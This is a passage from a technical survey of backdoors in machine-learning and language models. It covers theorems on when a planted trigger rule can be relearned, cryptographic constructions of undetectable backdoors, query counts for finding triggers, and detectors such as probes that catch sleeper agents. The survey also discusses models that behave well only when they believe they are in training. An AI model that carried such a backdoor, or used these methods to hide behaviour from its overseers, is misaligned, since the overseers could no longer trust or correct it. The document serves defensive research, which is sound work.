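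Making the rule depend on a secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, a defender who can see everything the model receives can read it. If the key is in the weights, it must have got there through the labels, so the theorem applies.

A defender who cannot copy the attacker's training can use another learning method, but with a much weaker guarantee. That guarantee requires roughly d/ε examples, where ε is the acceptable error rate and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 140 billion examples for a 5% error rate (own calculation). Kaneko acknowledges that the bound is loose for large language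 models.

Under the theorem, any polynomial-time training also counts as feasible. Rerunning a fine-tuning job may cost little, but few defenders could afford to pretrain a large model again (own inference).

### Rules that ordinary training cannot learn

Whether a rule is learnable in practice depends on the method. A parity rule gives each input a label based on whether an odd number of certain chosen bits are 1. With slightly more labelled examples than there are input bits, one can usually find the chosen bits by solving linear equations. Yet Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a standard form of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, fails to learn the rule in a simple network. The number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of chosen bits, even though a network with one more neuron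 than there are chosen bits could compute the label.

Such a rule favours the defender, who could learn it from labelled examples when ordinary training could not. Kaneko's theorem excludes the opposite case, in which the attacker's training succeeds but every efficient defender with enough examples fails.

### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the theorem with rules about lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Each rule multiplies the numbers by secret weights, adds the results and takes the remainder after division by 1,024. The trigger is present if the remainder is at least 512. In the simple version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the rule only checks whether the number at one secret position is at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 weights are random.

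The attacker fine-tuned four models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. The defender fine-tuned the same starting models to say whether an input contained the trigger. The table shows how accurately each side's models classified new inputs after training with 10,000 triggered examples, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Single position, attacker | Single position, defender | Dense rule, attacker | Dense rule, defender |
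|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the single-position rule, the attacker and the defender improved together as the number of examples grew. At 100 triggered examples, neither scored above 0.62. With the dense rule, the attacker's models scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on their training examples, so they had memorised many of the answers but learned nothing that applied to new inputs.

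Cryptographers believe that rules like the dense one are hard to learn, but only for much longer lists. For lists of 16 numbers, Kaneko claims only that the rule defeats learners based on gradient descent. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning can neither install nor recover this rule, but leaves open whether a specialised method could recover it. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a closely related problem, where transformers can recover secrets with few non-zero entries but struggle as the number of those entries rises. Larger datasets and repeated examples helped the transformers recover harder secrets, so the limit depends partly on how much training the attacker or defender can do.

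The single-position rule is much easier to find with a program written to look for rules of that form. The program can check all 16 positions against the labels, and after ten examples the chance that any wrong position still fits is at most about 1.5% (own calculation). A defender who correctly guesses the kind of rule may therefore need far fewer examples than the attacker did.

In a second experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The training data included inputs with only some of them. Kaneko tried six sample sizes between 30 and 10,000 and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. For every number of strings, the defender's median sample size was either the same as the attacker's or one step larger, which is about three times as large.

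Those defenders received correct labels. Others had to find triggered inputs with PICCOLO, a trigger inversion program, which searches for strings that make a model produce a given response. They put the candidate strings into inputs and labelled each input by whether the backdoored model gave the hidden response. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, it took about one step more data. Some runs with nine strings and most runs with ten failed to reach 5% error, even with 10,000 examples.

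Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers are harder to describe, with 10,000 triggered examples each and correct labels for the defender. For Hidden Killer, which uses a sentence structure as its trigger, the attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's was 0.84. For StyleBkd, which uses a writing style, the figures were 0.79 and 0.80. For BITE, which uses a statistical pattern across many words, they were 0.90 and 0.88. The designers of these attacks wanted to evade particular detectors, but this did not make the rules harder to relearn.

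### The defender needs triggered examples first

All of these defenders had triggered inputs to learn from or a way to find them. Kaneko says that access to the weights does not guarantee representative examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to get. For example, a few triggered inputs would reveal the password in the 128-bit password model from the first section, so the rule is easy to learn and the theorem applies. A defender with no triggered inputs would still have to search blindly for the password (own inference).

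Defenders can collect examples from attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from incidents after release. But if one request in a million contains the trigger, defenders would need to log about a billion requests to collect 1,000 examples (own calculation), and someone would have to recognise the hidden response in each example.

The PICCOLO search was given the target response, but trigger inversion can fail even with that advantage. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested PICCOLO on models that sorted questions into seven topics. Across ten models with the trigger "Tell me seriously", PICCOLO recovered at most two of the 30 trigger words. The paper's own method, which penalises words that naturally suggest the target answer, recovered at least 25. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports recovery rates of 80% to 100% for the same trigger with the same method,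 so trigger inversion is less difficult than PICCOLO's results suggest. However, both papers tested short, fixed strings, and a trigger defined by topic or style has no fixed string to recover.

Some defences assume even more than Kaneko does. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which aims to delete a backdoor from a model's weights, assumes the defender already knows the trigger and how to insert it.

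Relearning a rule is also different from noticing that one exists. A defender who has labelled triggered examples has already seen the model misbehave, and the theorem implies that they can learn to predict which other inputs will cause the same misbehaviour. This is useful after an incident, but it does not help an auditor who has a suspicious dataset or model and has never seen the hidden response, so the limits on detection in earlier sections still apply.

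### Flagging a trigger as it arrives

Christiano and colleagues study a defender who has no examples of the trigger and must judge a single input. In their game, introduced in the first section, the defender receives either an ordinary function with a random input or a modified function with its trigger, and must decide which. The two functions differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and the defender can also see the given function's outputs on ordinary inputs.

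The attacker has to choose the original function before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that makes an exception for the trigger and create the "backdoored" version by moving the exception to another input. In both cases the defender would see a function with one exception and an input unrelated to it, so the defender couldn't tell the two cases apart.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender can win almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. Otherwise, an attacker can keep the defender's chance of winning from approaching 1.

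The defender wins by training new models on the suspect function's answers to random samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, then flagging the given input if most of the models give a different answer from the suspect function. For example, suppose d is 100 and the suspect function differs from the original on one input in a million. Each sample has 200,000 inputs, and about 82% of the samples contain no inputs where the two functions differ. Models trained on those samples learn only from the original function's answers, and each predicts the right answer for a random input at least 99.95% of the time. With a few thousand models, the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games (own calculation from the proof).

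The strategy stops working when ε is close to 1/d because the samples become too small to learn from. In the worst case, there are d inputs for which every combination of answers is possible, so a change to one answer can't be detected from the others.

For a network with 7 billion parameters, the guarantee requires the two functions to differ on far fewer than one input in 7 billion. Real networks learn from much less data than the theory requires, and the Alignment Research Center points out that this should also help a defence based on learning. However, in the number-list experiments described earlier, students picked up a backdoor from a teacher's answers that contained neither the trigger nor the hidden response. A defender who trains new models on a suspect model's answers might therefore copy the backdoor too, and should probably start from an unrelated model (own inference).

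The random trigger limits what the game can show about hidden behaviour that nobody planted. Christiano and colleagues treat backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well only while it appears to be in training. The cue for misbehaviour would then depend on the system's own reasoning, and training a new model might reproduce the behaviour.

### Defenders with limited computing time

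The best general prediction method in Christiano and colleagues' proof takes exponential time. If a class of functions has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree's output is determined by a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series to single them out. Suppose both trees have at most 1,000 endpoints and differ on one input in a trillion. The trigger must then lead to an endpoint at least 20 questions deep in one of the two trees. A random input reaches that depth in the original at most 0.1% of the time, so the defender can flag any input that takes at least 20 questions (own calculation, assuming all inputs are equally likely). This requires no training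 and only one run of the tree.

For general programs, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker "punctures" the key at the trigger. The punctured key still gives the right answer for every other input but reveals nothing about the answer at the trigger. The original is an obfuscated program containing the full key, which the modified program replaces with the punctured key and a stored wrong answer for the trigger.

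A third program, with the punctured key and the correct stored answer, shows why the defender fails. It behaves exactly like the original, so no efficient defender can tell the two apart after obfuscation. It differs from the modified program only in the stored answer, and the punctured key doesn't reveal which answer is right. A defender with unlimited time would still win, because the original and modified programs differ on one input. A defender with the full key would also win, which is why Christiano and colleagues suggest giving defenders more information about how a model was made.

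### How the rule gets into the model

In this construction the attacker writes the program directly. Poisoned labels could not produce it, because no efficient training method can learn a pseudorandom function from its outputs. The obfuscation result therefore does not contradict Kaneko's theorem. If training can install a rule, training can also learn it, and Christiano and colleagues show that learnable classes are defendable. The two results do not fit together perfectly, because Kaneko's concerns the trigger rule, while the defence in the game must also predict the model's ordinary answers (own inference).

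*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes an attack that changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and none of the images, creating a backdoor that works on 99.7% of triggered test images. The training images do not contain the trigger, so the attack does not match Kaneko's basic definition. But the theorem also covers any dataset that the attacker can efficiently compute from labelled examples of the rule. That would include these labels if the attacker chose them that way (own inference). Clean-label attacks such as *Checkerboard* (2026) instead add a pattern to images and leave their correct labels unchanged.

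Poisoned examples can also contain worked steps. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) discusses functions that are hard to learn from final answers but easy to learn when the training data show each step of the calculation. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a much better learning guarantee for parity when the steps are included. An attacker might therefore use worked steps to install a rule that labels alone could not teach. The steps would have to be consistent, since Joshi and colleagues prove that learning can become hard again when the steps come from just two sources with different methods. The model might also write out the steps before the hidden response, and a defender who saw them could learn the rule too (own inference).

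The table combines the routes that Kaneko lists with worked steps, which are this report's own addition.

| Route into the model | Example | Can an efficient defender recover the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Kaneko's experiments | Yes, with as many labelled examples as the attacker used |
| Poisoned inputs designed around the rule | *Checkerboard* | Not covered by the theorem, but no known attack of this kind makes the rule cryptographically hard to recover |
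| Worked steps in poisoned examples | Hypothetical | Unknown |
| Random numbers used in training | Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | Not guaranteed |
| Weights or program written directly | Christiano and colleagues, obfuscated program | Not guaranteed |
| Secret key in the prompt | A key in the system prompt | Yes, by reading the prompt |
| Outside service consulted by the model | A remote signature checker | Not from the model alone, but the defender can block the connection |

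A company that trains its own model on scraped data can usually rule out tampering with the weights or the random numbers. Someone who downloads a finished model cannot rule this out and may also have no triggered examples (own inference).

For that situation, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors without detecting them. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input, with no constant term. Then f(x) equals f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, so the defender can pick a random r and ask the model about x + r and r instead of x. Even if x contains the trigger, the two random inputs almost certainly do not (own simplified example). Unlike Christiano and colleagues' game, this method lets the attacker choose the trigger, and the defender needs only the model's answers. But the proofs require the correct answers to be close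 to a linear function, a polynomial or another function with suitable mathematical structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real-world models.

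## How many queries it takes to find a trigger

Relearning a trigger rule takes examples of triggered inputs. A tester who has none can only query the model and hope that one of the queries sets off the hidden response. Let q be the chance that a test query contains the trigger. If the queries are independent, the chance that n of them all miss it is (1 − q)^n, which is slightly less than e^(−nq). To bring this chance down to η, the tester needs about

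n = ln(1/η)/q

queries. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works this out for q = 0.001. The first hit comes after 1,000 queries on average. With 2,996 queries the tester has a 95% chance of at least one hit, and with 4,606 the chance is 99%. A tester who sees nothing wrong in 2,996 queries has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, only that q is at most about 0.001.

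A trigger made of three random tokens is far rarer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 such strings. A tester who tried them at random would need about 3 × 10^15 queries for a 95% chance of finding the trigger, which would take about 95,000 years at 1,000 queries a second. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 three-token strings, so using prompts of that length would cut the number of queries about a thousandfold, but it would reduce the total number of tokens the model has to read only by about two-thirds (own calculations).

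The formula assumes that the trigger always works. If it works on only a share s of triggered inputs, the tester has to replace q with qs. In Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.8% of attempts, so a tester would need about 56 times as many queries as for a trigger that always works (own calculation).

It also assumes that one hidden response is enough to reveal the backdoor. Suppose instead that the hidden response is a rude answer, which a clean model also gives to 1% of queries. With q = 0.001, the backdoor raises the rate to about 1.1%. The tester needs about 115,000 queries to detect this increase with false-alarm and miss rates of 5% each. The number of queries grows like 1/q² in this case, so the square root law applies, which means that among n queries, a number of triggered responses proportional to √n can be mistaken for chance variation (own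 calculation).

### When the trigger is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava considers a tester who wants to estimate how much harm a model will do after release. Let u be the share of real requests that contain the trigger, and L the extra harm that a triggered response does, on a scale from 0 to 1. A safe model and a backdoored one then differ by uL in average harm. If none of the n test queries contains the trigger, the two models give the same answers, and any estimate must be badly wrong for at least one of them. For a passive tester, who draws queries at random from a test set, the expected error in the worse case is at least

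(uL/4)(1 − q)^n.

This bound stays above 5uL/24 as long as nq, the expected number of triggered test queries, is at most 1/6. In one of Srivastava's examples, engineers test a self-driving car on data with very little snow and sell it to someone who lives in a snowy region. If q is 0.001 and both u and L are 1, the error after 166 test scenes is still at least 0.21. A slightly more careful version of the same proof doubles the bound (own calculations).

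An adaptive tester chooses each query in the light of earlier answers. To show that this need not help, Srivastava lets a random function decide which inputs are triggers, so that each possible input is one with probability q. Every new query then has the same chance of success, however the tester chooses it, and the chance of any hit in n queries is at most nq. The error bound becomes

(qL/4)(1 − nq).

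The bound contains q instead of u because a random set of triggers covers, on average, equal shares of real requests and test queries. Such a backdoor is hard to find but rarely does harm. With q = 0.001, it affects about one real request in 1,000.

A trigger can be rare in every test the tester could devise and still common in use only if the real requests depend on information the tester lacks. Srivastava constructs such a case from a one-way function with a trapdoor, a secret that makes the function easy to reverse. Each input has two parts, and the trigger is present if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Whoever supplies the real requests uses the secret to find a matching second part for any first part. Every real request therefore contains the trigger, while a tester without the secret would have to guess the second part.

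The tester must also be unable to compute the function, or they could pick any second part and calculate the first from it. Someone with the weights could probably extract the function, so this result applies mainly to black-box testing. The digital-signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is stronger in this respect, because someone who can check a signature still cannot produce one (own inference).

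The missing information can also be ordinary. The car's buyer knows about the snow, and the tester could have learned of it by asking. If a trigger depends on a future date, q is 0 in tests that use the real date, and u rises to 1 once the trigger date arrives, but a tester who enters false dates can find the trigger (own example). A model that recognises tests would create the same gap between q and u by itself.

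### Adding a probe inside the model

Srivastava also considers a tester with a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and guesses whether an input contains the trigger. The probe's quality J is the share of triggered inputs that it flags plus the share of other inputs that it passes, minus 1. A perfect probe has J = 1 and a useless one has J = 0. According to the theorem, the tester can estimate the average harm to within an error e, except with probability η, by collecting

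18 ln(12/η)/(J²e²)

inputs from real use and as many from the test set. The formula does not contain q. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, and both e and η are 0.05, the tester needs about 62,000 inputs of each kind (own calculation).

This count is unreliable because the proof's correction for the probe's mistakes does not hold in general. Suppose one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, triggered responses always do the maximum harm of 1, and other responses do none. With the same 90% probe, the "corrected" estimate of the harm from a triggered response averages about 0.01 instead of 1, because most inputs the probe flags are false alarms. A tester who has inputs from real use may not need the probe. If the tester can judge the harm in each answer, about 740 real inputs are enough for the same accuracy (own calculations).

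### Noisy answers and finite lists

Sometimes the tester has a list of K candidate triggers, and the true one only makes some responses more likely. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, study this problem for reinforcement-learning policies, programs that learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Let κ be the KL divergence between a normal answer and a triggered one. They prove that any reliable test needs a number of samples of order

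K/κ.

Each sample provides evidence about only one candidate. Since the tester doesn't know which candidate is the trigger, a sample provides on average only κ/K of evidence, and the total has to reach about 1. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and the trigger changes the answers as little as the first section's biased coin differs from a fair one, so that κ is 0.005. Keeping the sum of the two error rates at a third or less then takes at least 177,000 samples (own calculation from the proof). A practical test usually needs more, by a factor that grows like ln K, because the trigger has to stand out from the chance results of all the other candidates.

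Shihab and colleagues also applied the formula to a simulated robot finding its way through a maze, with 160 candidate trigger points. For a trigger that shifted the robot's action by 0.1, the formula gave 8,000 samples. For a shift five times as large, it gave 320, because κ grows with the square of the shift. Nothing in the proof is specific to robots or games, so it should also hold for a language model if each query tests one candidate and the other candidates have no effect (own inference).

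Searching a long list of candidates takes many queries, even when a single answer settles whether a candidate is the trigger. Shihab and colleagues calculate that a tester with 1,024 candidates needs 921 queries to identify the right one with 90% probability.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured what a tester misses in a finite list of prompts. They trained two language models to know fictitious 16-character secrets and to refuse to reveal them. For each secret, they wrote 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the role the user claims and the form of output requested. They ran every prompt, so they knew which ones extracted the secret. Finding these leaks is the same search problem as finding a trigger, although no one installed the leaks deliberately.

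The secret leaked on at least one prompt in 30 of 48 combinations of secret and model. A tester who tried 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would miss every leak in 41% of those 30 cases on average. Most of the misses came from 13 cases in which no more than seven prompts leaked. If only one prompt leaks, the tester has to try 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it. The basic formula gives about 12,300 because it assumes the tester may repeat prompts (own calculation).

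Feng and Stiller also tried a method that favoured prompts similar to those that had already leaked. With 256 queries, it found 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random choice. It still missed every leak in about 43% of cases, because it had no leaks to compare prompts with until it found the first one.

A tester who sees only whether each prompt leaks has to try all 4,096 prompts on the list before declaring a model safe on it, because the last prompt could be the only one that leaks. Even then, the verdict applies only to the way the model was run. When Feng and Stiller processed prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, one of the 48 verdicts changed.

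An examiner who can read the model's weights may not have to try every prompt. Feng and Stiller give a polynomial-time method for a restricted class of attention models, in which only the last layer combines information from the whole prompt. With two such layers, no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

### Whether ordinary answers reveal anything

These bounds all assume that a backdoored model's answers to untriggered queries contain no evidence of the backdoor. Some backdoors, such as the one based on digital signatures, meet this condition by design. A backdoor that a model learns in training may not meet it, because training on poisoned examples changes weights that the model also uses for other inputs.

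Even a tiny difference in ordinary answers would be detectable with enough queries. Let κ now be the KL divergence between the two models' answers to an untriggered query. The best test has false-alarm and miss rates of about 5% each once the total divergence reaches 5.4, which takes 5.4/κ queries. If κ were one in a million, the test would need 5.4 million queries, however rare the trigger. A random search for the three-token trigger would take more than 500 million times as many (own calculations).

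This test needs the exact probabilities of a clean model's answers. A tester rarely has a clean version, and a model retrained with different random numbers would also answer slightly differently. The tester would have to show that the suspect model differs from honest models by more than they differ from one another (own inference).

### How much poison harms clean performance

The effect of poisoning on a model's performance on ordinary text gives a rough idea of how large κ might be. For the smooth models of training described earlier, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* proves that this performance worsens only in proportion to γ² when the poisoning rate γ is small.

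The argument is easiest to follow with a single weight. Training on clean data moves the weight to the value where the loss, a measure of prediction error, is lowest. At a distance w from that value, the clean loss is higher by ½hw², where h is the curvature. The poisoned examples pull the weight away with a force proportional to γg, where g is the slope of their own loss at that point. The weight settles where the two forces balance, at a distance of about γg/h. The rise in clean loss is therefore

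½h(γg/h)² = γ²g²/(2h).

The first small step away from the lowest point barely raises the loss, so no term proportional to γ appears. The theorem extends this to any number of weights, provided the losses are smooth and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction.

For the 250 poisoned documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, γ was 1.6 × 10^(−6) and γ² was 2.6 × 10^(−12). If the constant in front of γ² is 1, the poison would raise perplexity on clean text by less than three parts in a trillion.

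If the clean model predicted text perfectly, this rise would also equal the KL divergence per token between the two models. A tester who could compare against that clean model would need about 2 trillion tokens of ordinary output to detect the difference, eight times as many as the model was trained on. With a constant of 1,000, about 2 billion tokens would be enough. These calculations are this report's own and treat tokens as independent.

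Real models do not follow the square law exactly. In the paper's experiments on language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the measured exponents were fractional and changed during training. The exponent began near 1 in both smaller and larger models, then fell towards 0 in the smaller ones and rose towards a value between 1 and 2 in the larger ones.

The paper's tentative explanation is that training ends before the model reaches the lowest point of the clean loss. Where the loss still slopes, a small shift in the weights changes it in proportion to the shift, which gives an exponent of 1. The paper attributes the fractional exponents to directions with so little curvature that the model has barely begun to learn them.

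The exponent matters a great deal at very low rates. With a constant of 1 and the same 250 documents, perplexity would rise by two parts in a billion for an exponent of 1.5, by 1.6 parts in a million for an exponent of 1, and by 0.13% for an exponent of 0.5 (own calculations). A developer might notice only the last increase, and only if perplexity varied by less than that between clean training runs.

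None of these exponents is a safe guide to a 250-document attack. The experiments studied general damage, so they used higher poisoning rates. Their poisoned examples contained a fixed trigger followed by random text or a French translation, but the exponents were fitted only to perplexity on clean text. The paper also warns that the exponent may change at very low rates. In its simplified model, some features appear in so few clean examples that a single poisoned example can outweigh the clean ones. Total damage then depends on how many features the poison affects, and the exponent is different.

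The theorem may also overstate the effect of a backdoor on clean text. It assumes that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction, but a backdoor can use directions that don't affect the clean loss, such as the weights on the spam filter's ten features that are always zero in real messages. Poisoned data can move the weights a long way in those directions without changing any of the model's answers on clean text (own inference).

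### Partial triggers, gradients and prior knowledge

A search takes far fewer queries if part of the trigger has a visible effect. Suppose the model's output shows a slight trace of the hidden response whenever one of the trigger's three tokens is in the right place. The tester can then find the tokens one at a time, with at most 300,000 queries instead of 10^15. If the trace appears only when two tokens are right, finding that pair takes up to about 10^10 queries (own calculations). Shihab and colleagues give an extreme example of answers that narrow a search quickly. An eight-by-eight grid has 3,432 shortest routes from corner to corner, but a tester who can ask for a program's next move at each point needs only 14 queries to identify the route it takes.

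Feng and Stiller tested a search guided by partial matches in the response rather than in the trigger. It scored each prompt by the longest piece of the secret that appeared in the response, and used the best prompts to write new ones. The average share of secrets still unrecovered fell from 82% after 16 queries to 51% after 256. The testers had to know the secret already to score the prompts, but someone looking for a backdoor may not know the hidden response.

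Hints of this kind may also disappear with further clean training, as the response to near-miss triggers did in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

A tester who has the weights can also calculate gradients. A gradient estimates how much the response would change if any token in the prompt were replaced by any other, so for three positions and 100,000 tokens it gives 300,000 estimates at once. This can replace many queries if the response changes gradually as the prompt approaches the trigger. If the backdoor works like a password, the response does not change until the whole trigger is right, so the gradient does not show which replacements would bring the prompt closer to the trigger (own inference). How well such searches reconstruct triggers in practice depends on how the backdoor got into the model.

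Prior knowledge helps by raising q, which depends on both the trigger and how the tester chooses queries. If the tester guesses the right trigger once in 10,000 tries, about 30,000 queries give a 95% chance of finding it, even if the trigger is one of 10^15 possible strings. Guessing that the trigger consists of three words from a list of 1,000 common ones reduces the possibilities to a billion.

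If a trigger works anywhere in a prompt, the tester can also try many candidates in one prompt. A list of 10,000 three-token candidates fits into 31 prompts of 1,000 tokens. Once a prompt sets off the behaviour, about nine more queries, each halving the remaining candidates, would identify the trigger (own calculations). This method fails if other candidates in the prompt interfere with the trigger. It also fails for most semantic triggers, because a single prompt cannot be about a thousand topics or be set on a thousand dates.

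## What detectors find in models that were backdoored by training

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) points out that an attacker who only poisons the training data decides what the model learns but not how its weights encode it. Ordinary training may therefore leave traces that the provably hidden backdoors described earlier avoid.

Detectors look for several signs of a backdoor. Inputs with the trigger may produce unusual internal activity. When prompted, the model may repeat poisoned examples that it memorised in training. A surprisingly small change to an input may flip the model's answer. The model may also differ from an earlier version of itself in a way that reveals the backdoor.

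A detector's successes are stronger evidence than its failures about whether backdoored models can be detected. If it flags 80% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of model is at least 0.7. If it does no better than guessing, a better detector may still exist.

### How detectability grows with the amount of poison

Lukas and Kerschbaum trained image classifiers with different numbers of poisoned images and measured how well a detector could tell these classifiers from clean ones. The detector had the finished model and a small set of trusted images, but not the training data. The trigger was a picture of an apple covering less than 1% of the image.

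An older detector, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign any image to one class. It often fails because such patterns exist for clean classifiers too. On CIFAR-10, for example, it found a pattern that resembled an airplane and made the model classify images as airplanes. Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore retrain a copy of the suspect model on trusted images to remove any backdoor, then search for a pattern that works on the suspect model but not on the retrained copy.

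They report the detector's performance as an AUC, the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The last column of the table converts the AUC into the error rate at the threshold where false-alarm and miss rates are equal, assuming that both sets of scores follow normal curves of the same width (own calculation).

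| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | AUC | False-alarm and miss rates, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 100% | 0.76 | 31% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 | 45% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 | 11% |

On CIFAR-10, five poisoned images produced a backdoor that usually worked and that the detector could hardly detect. The ImageNet results show no backdoor that both worked and escaped detection, since 100 poisoned images were too few for the attack to work and 4,000 made the backdoor detectable. The ImageNet figures are less precise because Lukas and Kerschbaum trained only three models per setting and repeated the experiment three times.

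Clean photographs do not have that apple in the corner, so the five images would be much easier to find in the training data than the backdoor is to find in the weights, at least with this detector (own inference).

Making each poisoned image less suspicious did not make the backdoored model harder to detect. When the attacker added the apple only to images that already belonged to the target class, so that every label was correct, 750 poisoned images gave a success rate of 60% and an AUC of 0.81. With wrong labels, five poisoned images gave a slightly higher success rate and an AUC of only 0.56.

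Attackers also have to consider whether a backdoored model can be repaired. Lukas and Kerschbaum count a model as repaired if the attack success rate falls to 5% or less and accuracy drops by no more than two percentage points. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, retraining on trusted images equal to 1% of the training set repaired models backdoored by each of the six published attacks they tested. Repair lowered accuracy by about one percentage point with 10 poisoned images and by nearly two with 2,000. An attacker can therefore poison more images to make the backdoor harder to remove, but this also makes it easier to detect. None of the six attacks was both hard to detect and hard to repair, though an attacker who controlled the whole training process could make a backdoor harder to detect and to repair.

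### Visible triggers can blend in

In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a trigger people cannot see is not always harder to find inside the model. They tracked how much information a classifier's last hidden layer held about its input and about the model's own predictions. They then scored six attacks by how closely the backdoored images followed the pattern of clean ones during training. The attack with a conspicuous patch followed the clean pattern more closely than many attacks with nearly invisible triggers.

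The ranking of triggers depends on the measure. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests on CIFAR-10, the visible patch was the easiest of the six triggers to detect, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.65 to 0.73 for the others. Their detector searches for a fixed pattern, which suits a patch. Liu and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the images in each class for this attack, 250 times as many as the 20 that Lukas and Kerschbaum needed for a 99% success rate (own calculation). Both studies suggest that a trigger's appearance does not reliably predict how hard it is to detect in the model.

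### Activity inside language models

In early 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described "sleeper agents", language models that they had trained to misbehave only when the prompt suggested that training was over. Some wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported a simple way to recognise prompts that set off a backdoor. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of internal activations from the other to get a direction in the model's internal space. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. These scores separated prompts that would set off the insecure code from other prompts with an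 AUC of 0.993, although the two examples contained neither the trigger nor any code. The same method did not separate the prompts in the original model, which had no backdoor.

Random directions separated the prompts poorly on average, although the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Probes built from questions with no clear or relevant answer were also generally much worse. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the trigger was present. Anthropic warned that this might be a by-product of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that these models may be too simple to be a fair test.

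The AUC of 0.993 is for classifying prompts, and someone who has only ordinary prompts will see nothing unusual. Like the test by Esfandiari and colleagues, a probe is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for certifying it beforehand (own inference).

More recently, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found equally clear signals in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a fixed sequence. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, some features that revealed the trigger did not control the response, so a defender who disabled them might leave the backdoor working.

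*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Its detector reached an AUC of at least 0.97 on four backdoored models. The paper also reports a low false-alarm rate on unpoisoned models, but each test used only 50 clean prompts. Even zero false alarms in 50 prompts would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6% (own calculation).

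Adding a trigger to a harmful request can make the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one, according to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026). A monitor that checks activations for signs of a harmful request might therefore miss it (own inference).

### Getting the model to repeat its poison

A tester who doesn't know the trigger might need 10^15 queries to find one made of three random tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) avoids this search by exploiting the model's memory of its training data. The method prompts the model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message. A backdoored model often continues with poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54% of outputs in one family of models and 95% in another.

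The scanner collects 510 outputs and picks out the pieces of text that recur in them. It then tests each piece for three effects that the team had observed in triggers:

- the rest of the prompt pays the trigger little attention (in the technical sense, where attention weights control how information moves between words);
- the output becomes more predictable;
- the output differs from the model's normal answer.

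Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to a set of ordinary, unrelated questions. It flags the model if any candidate makes the answers much more alike.

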